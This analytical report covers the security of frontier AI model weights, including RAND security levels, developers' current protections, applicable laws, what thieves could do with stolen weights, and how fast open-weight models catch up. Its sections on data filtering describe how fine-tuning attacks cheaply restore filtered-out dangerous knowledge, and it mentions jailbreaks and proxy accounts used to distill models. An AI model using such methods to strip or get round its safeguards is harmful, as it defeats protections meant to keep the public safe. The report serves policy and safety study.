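Each level has a goal, the class of attacker to stop, and a list of measures estimated to be the minimum for reaching it. The lists are not meant as a compliance standard, and a company could put every measure in place and still lose its weights through one gap. Extra spending on software security won't stop an employee who takes bribes, and guarding one server well doesn't help if there is another copy on a badly guarded one.

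The experts mostly agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, which would make a developer close to SL3 nearly safe. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly obstruct a top-priority state operation. If they are right, even SL5 would fail against a government that wanted the weights badly enough, though it might still stop the more routine attempts. RAND's levels are a compromise between these positions, so the line between SL3 and SL4 is not a measured fact.

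### Where the leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. In Faisal's account, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Zougkalas, 2026) attributes the same rating to the same two unnamed sources. Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the National Security Council and has since looked into how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

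Anthropic disputed the article's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection, because many SL3 measures are hard to see from outside. An outsider can't easily count the people with access to the weights or check whether anyone reads the logs. But while Anthropic may have defenses that RAND didn't know about, it may also have weaknesses that only an inspection would reveal.

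According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so this covers all of the company's strongest current models. Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and states that attack through new chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no other frontier developer has good enough security either, and that it is investing heavily to reach that standard.

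RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic counts such a person as a sophisticated insider, then by its own account it falls short of SL3 in at least one respect. So "at or just below SL3" is probably about right for Anthropic, even though that rating relies on anonymous sources. There is less public evidence about OpenAI, and it comes mainly from the two sources and Rosen.

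Anthropic also has its own scale, and its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is different from RAND's SL3. Shortly before introducing ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4, the company changed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of weakening the standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. Anthropic called the change minor and stated the exclusion in its published policy. Whether the company met its standard therefore depends partly on which version is used.

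Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections, which applied to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, had only the less extensive ASL-2 protections. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, because a thief gains less from a weaker model.

Other developers have said more about their security goals than about their current security. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or chemical weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, set itself the standard of preventing theft by a motivated attacker without state backing, which is close to what SL3 requires against outside attackers. Meta's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It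 promises to protect the company's most dangerous models against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. None of these policies shows that an outsider has checked the defenses.

AI developers seem to be taking spies more seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they are hiring former intelligence staff, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA. Experience of dealing with intelligence agencies is one of RAND's requirements for SL4, and one of the easier ones to meet, since a company can hire people much faster than it can rebuild its data centers.

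### What the main defenses cost

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues named several measures that AI companies should treat as urgent. They thought a company that prioritized these measures could implement most of them within about a year. Many belong to SL3, so if the December 2026 rating is right, the two best-known developers still hadn't implemented them all two and a half years later, probably because the measures interfere with research and with running a popular service.

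**Fewer copies.** Each copy of the weights has to be guarded, and a forgotten one may have almost no protection. RAND recommends that developers keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. But a company with many millions of users has to run its model on many machines, often in several data centers. Researchers also need the weights for experiments, and some customers and partners run the model on their own equipment. A developer that uses outside hosts depends on their security too, as customers of Fireworks AI learned in October 2026.

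RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number is very small, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. AI researchers work with the weights constantly, and their experiments take longer if someone else has to approve them.

One proposed way to reduce the conflict between security and speed is to let researchers use the weights without reading them. A researcher who wants to test a model or train it further rarely needs to see the file. Software can accept the researcher's instructions, run the job and return the results, without offering any command that copies the weights. However, someone has to build the software, and unusual experiments won't fit it.

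**Limits on outgoing data.** The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while its answers are short pieces of text, so a developer can cap how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take nearly 12 days to copy out, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic announced early controls of this kind in May 2025. At SL4, the limit has to be in the hardware, so that an intruder who has taken over the software can't switch it off.

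RAND's experts had a heated debate about these limits, and a simple calculation shows why. If a million people are using a hosted model at once and each receives 200 bytes of text a second, the service sends out 200 megabytes a second, or a terabyte about every 83 minutes. A cap on total traffic that allowed this would hardly slow a thief, so the developer has to set much tighter limits on individual machines or connections and watch for someone using many of them at once. Some experts thought developers could do this without significantly limiting legitimate use. Others called the limits ineffective and said they would severely disrupt legitimate work.

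**Encrypted computation.** Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the machine's administrator can't look into. This would be especially valuable for a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company.

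RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is the right next step. But in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for large-scale use, and rated it harder to implement than its other urgent measures. RAND includes it in security level 4 (SL4). Confidential computing wouldn't protect against an authorized employee who can get the weights some other way.

**Isolated networks.** The most drastic measure is to disconnect the machines that hold the weights from all outside networks. At SL5, a developer would train and study its models on an isolated network, under rules that stop even authorized staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Engineers couldn't plug in a laptop to find a fault, and RAND recommends accepting longer outages to keep the network closed.

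A hosted model is especially hard to isolate because customers have to be able to reach it. "Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 RAND report, judged that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable states was not yet feasible. It recommended developing a device similar to a hardware security module, the sealed box that banks use to protect encryption keys. A bank's computers can use a key through the box, but the key never leaves it. An equivalent for AI would accept questions and return answers while keeping the weights inside. It would be much harder to build, because it would have to handle models that need many chips working together.

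Some of these changes affect the buildings. According to a 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, attackers could steal models from today's top data centers, and even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were likely vulnerable. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, said that dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them for the necessary security. If he is right, developers who put off SL4 and SL5 make those levels more expensive to reach with every data center they build.

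Governments would probably have to help developers defend their weights. RAND expected that the full SL5 measures would need assistance from the national security community, and that developing defenses against the strongest attackers might take about five years. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that Rosen also wants more government involvement and thinks AI companies would benefit from classified assessments of the threats against them. Rosen acknowledges that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting employees' access could slow model development.

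It isn't clear how much the SL4 and SL5 measures would slow research. RAND's experts gave very different estimates of what they would cost, and disagreed most about those that affect productivity and collaboration. Protecting research secrets as well would add to the difficulty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an important idea can leak in a conversation, so the higher levels of protection for ideas may involve restricting researchers' travel and communication. A developer could reasonably protect its weights much better than its ideas, since weights are a file it can restrict access to. But someone who stole the ideas would still need the data and computing power to train their own model.

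A company has a strong reason not to adopt these measures alone. It would bear the whole delay, its rivals could overtake it, and the public would receive much of the benefit. This is a good argument for making the measures compulsory. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

### What the law requires

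Lawmakers have so far mostly required developers to have a security policy and publish it. None of the main laws requires a particular security level on RAND's scale.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for stopping insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. The state can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but the developer decides how strong the practices should be. A company can therefore comply even if it openly says its security isn't designed to stop attacks by national governments.

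SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft with no known victims might not have to report it under this rule, so the law is unlikely to reveal much about how often such thefts happen. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

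The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. This minimum is close to the goal of SL3. Signatories must also encrypt the weights, restrict access to them, and keep a register of the devices and places that hold them.

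Anthropic has signed the code. The company's exclusion of sophisticated insiders fits rather badly with this goal, although the code doesn't specify how sophisticated an insider a company must be able to stop. Meta refused to sign and must still comply with the AI Act, but it can choose another way of showing that it does.

The code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in its own right, and signatories must send the authorities a first report within five days of learning about it. This could reveal thefts that California's rule would miss, if the developer notices them. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, evidently because its drafters saw little point in guarding weights when equally good ones are freely available.

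## What can the people who obtain the weights do with them?

How much protection is lost when weights are leaked or stolen depends on who gets them and whether they can run the model. According to RAND, a person who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in calculations. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

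### The cost of running a large model

Anthropic and OpenAI don't say how large their models are, but the Chinese developer Moonshot AI does for Kimi K3, an open-weight model it published in July 2026. The model's download page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and reports scores close to those of Claude Fable 5 on many tests.

To run a model at a useful speed, the specialized chips known as accelerators need to hold all of its weights in memory. The amount of memory is

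memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

K3's weight files take up 1.56 terabytes. If all 2.8 trillion weights used 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. Most do, but some parts of the model use 16 bits per weight, according to a guide to K3 from Runpod, a company that rents out accelerators.

Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six of them could hold the weights. Running the model also takes memory for the conversations it is processing, and the smallest officially supported setup is one machine with eight B300s. Runpod rents this machine for $71.92 an hour, or about $52,000 a month if it runs continuously. Setting it up takes about an hour.

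LLaMA was far easier to run than K3. In March 2023, Willison ran the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, on a MacBook after shrinking it to 4 gigabytes. According to Willison's *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), within days somebody had it working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card, though it took ten seconds to produce each word or part of a word. K3 needs about 390 times as much memory as the MacBook version.

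Quantizing the weights greatly reduces the hardware needed to run a model. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes and need 20 B300s for the weights alone. Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits, but a thief who took a 16-bit model could do the rounding themselves, as Mistral did with Miqu. The software company Unsloth has shrunk K3 much further. Its 2-bit version reaches about 90% "top-1 accuracy" and its 1-bit version about 79%, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K3*. This presumably measures how often the smaller model picks the same next word as the original. The 1-bit version would then disagree with the original about one time in five, though many of these disagreements may be harmless choices between similar words.

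Another user deleted 256 of the 896 "experts" in each of K3's expert layers. Each expert is a block of weights, and K3 uses only 16 at a time. The result, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 REAP640 IQ1 S GGUF*, fits on a single Mac Studio desktop. The deletions preserve the model's ability in English and programming but sacrifice its ability in Chinese and Japanese.

| Model and version | Size | Hardware that ran it | Rental price per hour |
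|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest version, 4-bit, 2023 | 4 GB | A laptop | None needed |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s | $71.92 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,561 GB | 32 older H100s | $64 |
| Kimi K3, 1-bit | 594 GB | 4 B200s | About $27 |
| Kimi K3, 1-bit with experts removed | 441 GB | A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory | None needed |

The H100 price comes from Hyperstack, another rental company, which ran K3 on older chips that the official instructions don't support. The B200 price is four times the hourly rate for one chip in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices*. The same source puts the cost of buying an eight-chip server at up to $500,000, but someone who needs one for an afternoon can rent it instead. Large numbers of chips can be hard to find, though. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in spring 2026, customers had already booked all the new capacity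 due to open before August or September.

### A state that keeps the weights secret

A hundred eight-chip machines would cost about $63 million a year to rent at Runpod's price, less than Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. A government could easily afford that, though it would probably use its own data centers so that no rental company could see what it was doing. If it couldn't get the newest chips, it could use a larger number of older ones.

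A government can try to use a hosted model through front companies, but the developer may refuse its requests or notice what it is working on. If the government had the weights, it could run thousands of copies to search for flaws in foreign software, and the developer would have no record of it. The government could also train the model further for its own purposes.

A state with a weapons program already has scientists, so it probably gains less from the model's basic biology knowledge than a beginner would. It could still gain a lot from help with harder problems. Anthropic judged that the unfiltered Fable 5 can significantly help well-resourced actors trying to make biological or chemical weapons.

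### A criminal group that sells access

Criminals could keep a stolen model to themselves and charge customers to use it. One eight-chip machine is enough to start, but Runpod's setup handles only about 16 long conversations at once. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for a full service, and renting that many would cost about $5 million a year at Runpod's price. A group that already breaks into other people's cloud accounts might run the model on those accounts and pay nothing for computers.

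The cost per customer could be low. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* estimates that serving many users at once costs about 10 cents per million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). At Runpod's higher price for the chips, serving them at the same speed would cost about 41 cents. Customers who wanted help with fraud or malware would probably pay much more than that for a model as good as the best hosted ones.

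Selling access to a model run from stolen weights would undermine API controls more than a state's secret copy would, because anyone who could find the seller and pay could get around the controls. But a seller has to advertise, and police or the developer's own investigators can pose as customers. The seller also has a good reason to keep the weights secret, since a buyer who obtained them could set up a competing service. No known leak or theft of weights seems to have led to such a business. The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI apparently preferred to resell access to accounts.

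### A small group seeking a biological or chemical weapon

A small group would need the least computing power because it has no customers to serve. Renting the eight-chip machine for forty hours would cost about $2,900, or about $1,100 with the 1-bit version. The group would have to give the rental company a name and a means of payment, but the company wouldn't normally see what the group asked the model.

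The group would find it much harder to get the weights. Few such groups could break into a leading developer's systems, so most would have to wait for a public leak, buy a copy, or find an employee willing to help. Even with a copy, they would need materials, equipment and practical skill, and companies that screen DNA orders could continue to do so.

If a state steals the weights and keeps them secret, most of the protection against small groups therefore remains, while a public leak removes it. For biological weapons, this difference probably matters more than anything else about an escape, because small groups with little expertise could gain the most from a model and are the least able to steal it.

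### The public after a leak

After a public leak, states, criminals and small groups can all download the model, along with millions of people who mean no harm. Some of them will make the model easier for others to use. When Meta published a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, users added 57 quantized versions and six fine-tuned ones in less than a day, according to Notebookcheck.

But few people own a computer that could run a model the size of K3, even in its smallest form. Most would need somebody else to host it, and reputable companies would probably refuse to host a leaked Claude or GPT model. Ordinary users might notice little change at first. The greater danger comes from the few who would spend a few thousand dollars, or use an illegal service, to get something the developer would refuse to provide.

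### What may outlast an escape

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. A more durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this approach.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. A milder filter used a second AI model in the last stage of training to keep documents that contained the keywords but were harmless.

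The researchers then asked the models fairly harmless questions about topics close to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. On a version where the models couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their other abilities didn't seem to suffer.

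O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 24,000 documents of the kind the filter was meant to remove. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, or about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. The attack took a few hours on two accelerators, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) price one such run at about $50 and estimate that an attacker who already had suitable training documents could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

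Collecting the documents may be the main obstacle. Building the question set and its collection of documents cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute. Filtering may therefore be most effective against a small group without experts. A state with a weapons program could write the missing documents itself, but it needs the model less.

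Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data is easy to get. They trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, and left out viral proteins. This made the largest model, with 3 billion weights, worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, although most of the loss was in a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the performance and cost at most about $80. An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), also concluded that attackers may be able to recover abilities that data filtering removed from biology models.

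Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, did stop models from using the abstract. But none of the defenses survived fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find the documents with a search tool, the model adds little, because the attacker could read them without the model. This is only partly reassuring, since a capable model can also explain a paper that its reader doesn't understand and connect it with others.

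Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make knowledge filtered out of a model's training data harder to restore. They removed medical documents from the data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. A model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

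That is 20 times as much, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2 million tokens is only about the length of 15 or 20 novels. The model also lost some knowledge of ordinary biology, and its advantage on medical questions over a model made with more precise filtering disappeared with longer fine-tuning.

All of these models are much smaller than K3, which has about 400 times as many weights as each model in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering had a stronger effect on the larger protein models, which is encouraging, but a much more capable model might be better at working out what its training data left out. Nobody seems to have shown that filtering would remain effective in a stolen model as large as those of the leading developers.

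O'Brien and colleagues suggest how a developer could filter its training data and still serve biomedical researchers. The model could look up the missing knowledge in a separate database, available only to trusted users. A thief who took the weights would also have to steal the database. This seems the most promising use of filtering for a hosted model, though the model might not serve researchers as well as one that had learned the subject.

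### How a leak compares with a planned release

A developer that plans to publish a model can leave dangerous material out of the training data. It can also fine-tune the model as an attacker would, and decide not to publish if the result is too dangerous. A developer that expects to host a model is likely to rely on filters outside the weights, so a leak may give the public dangerous knowledge that a planned release would have left out.

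The copy may also be a version from before safety training, which developers usually have, or a version without refusals, which they sometimes keep for testing. These versions help a skilled attacker little, but they save everyone else the work of removing the refusals. A leak also comes without warning. A leak in the first week would have removed most of the two-month head start that Anthropic gave cyber defenders with its first Mythos-class model.

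In other ways a leak does less harm than a planned release, which can come with software ready to run the model. The volunteers and companies behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, had support for K3 ready on the day it was published. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the work, which included new code for K3's unusual memory system and exact input format. A small additional model that predicts several words ahead made K3 about three times faster for a single user.

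Someone with only a stolen file would have to do much of this work without documentation. Small mistakes can make a good model look bad, as LLaMA's early users found. Moonshot AI warns developers that they must send K3's earlier reasoning back to it in each turn of a conversation, which a thief might not guess. A state could solve such problems, and AI coding tools have probably made them easier for everyone to solve. A thief who also took the developer's source code would avoid most of them.

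A leaked model also gets no updates from its developer, though its holders can give it a search tool or train it further. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, so a thief who took the older model in June would have been behind by November. The copy remains just as dangerous in absolute terms, but it gives its holders less of an advantage over people using newer models, including those who defend against attacks.

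### When a secret copy becomes public

A secret theft may later turn into a public leak, as probably happened with NovelAI. A government that gives stolen weights to several agencies and contractors has the same problem Meta had with its approved researchers, because any of them could leak the file or lose it to another thief.

Hacking tools have spread in this way. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. About a month after the most damaging release, criminals or state hackers used one of the tools to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA had wanted to keep the tools secret, and it had far more experience keeping secrets than most thieves of model weights would.

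Model weights may be a little harder to spread than hacking tools because they are much larger and need expensive computers to run. But a holder can pass on a model's abilities by distilling it into another model. A company that received stolen weights from its government could publish a model distilled from them. The original developer might suspect this but would find it hard to prove.

A holder might also publish the weights to hurt the developer or to hide who else had been using them. Criminals could do this when their business was about to fail. A state has stronger reasons to keep the weights secret while the model is better than anything its rivals can download, and publishing does less harm once they have something as good.

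Onward spread therefore does less damage the sooner equally capable open weights appear. Suppose a secret copy has a 10% chance of becoming public each year. If equally capable open weights appear after one year, about 10% of thefts would become public leaks while the leak still mattered. If they take three years to appear, about 27% would.

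## How soon do openly released models catch up anyway?

The controlled life of a hosted model, T, is the time from its completion until equally capable open weights exist. A stolen copy is worth little after that, so an escape can remove only the control that remains in T. If T is eight months and a thief takes the weights at the end of the sixth, the theft removes at most two months of control. A short T also leaves less time for an escape to happen.

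Most estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best hosted ones. Much of that range comes from differences in what people measured.

### How researchers measure the lag

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days between a publicly available hosted model first reaching the same score and the weights becoming public. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

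Many hosted models go unmatched by open-weight models for longer than the lag at release. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and the first model on Raschka's list to pass its score, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out 148 days later, yet the same data give a lag of only 64 days. The two figures differ because open-weight models improve in jumps. The lag is counted from the newest hosted model that each one matches, and slightly older hosted models have gone unmatched for longer.

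T also starts earlier than these measurements do, because developers test a model before releasing it and may give it to selected partners first. Anthropic's partners had a model of Fable 5's class in April. If that model was about as good as Fable 5, its controlled life was around seven months.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged hosted ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best hosted model was not significantly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks.

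"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is closer to what T means, because a model that scores higher in only 5% of recalculations is probably still worse.

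The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and combines the results using a statistical method that accounts for differences in task difficulty. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That implies a lag of six months. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

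### Why general scores can mislead

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, on Artificial Analysis's main index, and that GPT-5.4 was only 3.4 months older. The choice of tests therefore nearly doubled the measured lag of a single model.

CAISI found a much smaller gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public test than on one of its own unpublished tests. On the public test, GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On the unpublished one, PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. A test can't show much of a gap when every good model scores near the maximum. Developers can also train their models on public questions, or similar ones, without making them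 as good at real work. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, placed its coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

*How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* breaks the lag down by subject. The average across 18 measures stayed just under five months, but only because coding went from 15 months behind to one or two while most other subjects fell moderately further behind. The average is therefore a poor guide to the lag in any particular dangerous ability.

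### Hacking and biology

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

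A few weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had excellent general scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports K3's results on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most serious result is making the target run any code the attacker chooses, which the leading hosted models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and K3 on none. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The simulation had no active defenders, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once it had access to their network.

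Open-weight models soon narrowed that gap. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and by the end of September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in open weights looking dangerous. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an independent test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each, so attackers no longer need stolen weights to do this.

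Fasano and colleagues put the interval since Mythos Preview at five months. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier hosted models on an index of hacking tests and finds a slightly longer lag. The two figures measure different things. An attacker needs a model good enough for the attack, and an open-weight model may reach that point before it matches the best hosted model on everything.

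| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Approximate lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Edwards and Emberson |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
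| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

None of these measurements shows how far openly released models lag in biology, and UK AISI warns against generalizing its hacking results to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did.

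Judging by GPQA scores, open-weight models may have almost caught up on textbook biology, one of the subjects the test covers. They could be much further behind at helping with difficult laboratory problems. That ability is also harder to test than exploit writing, because a program can check whether an exploit works, but someone has to check a protocol in a laboratory.

### How distillation shortens the wait

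A developer can catch up faster by training its model on the answers of the hosted model it is chasing, which is called distillation. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the one in training is called the student. For example, a company that wants its model to get better at fixing software might send a few hundred thousand programming problems to the teacher through the API, run the code in the answers, and discard the answers that fail.

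The company then trains the student on the answers that are left. For each token in the teacher's answer, the student gives a probability that this token comes next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)]

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. After enough examples it also does better on problems the teacher never saw. The company can go further and have the teacher grade the student's own attempts.

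A developer can train a student model on a hosted teacher model's answers without taking the teacher's weights, and this saves much of the work of finding out how to make a model give good answers. It is also cheap. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, five billion tokens of answers would cost $125,000. The teacher's developer can ban accounts that seem to be collecting training data, but it can't simply stop giving out answers, because customers pay for them.

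Distillation is also an ordinary engineering method. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google makes its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distill companies' models for research. The dispute is about companies that secretly distill a competitor's models against its rules.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

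In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on an industrial scale. In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made a similar charge in a memo to federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander".

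On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory about China-based distillation campaigns. It names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk's account of the advisory, they had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this. The agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

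Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fraud. Only one of the misuse cases involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class, and that case was illicit distillation. So somebody had at least begun to copy these models within months of their release.

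It is far less clear how much distillation has helped the Chinese developers. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so billions of distilled tokens can't have replaced most of the training. They could still matter a great deal in the last stages, when developers train a model to use what it has already learned.

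Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this would explain why K3 has strong general scores but is weak at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training examples collected from Claude would contain few good answers to them.

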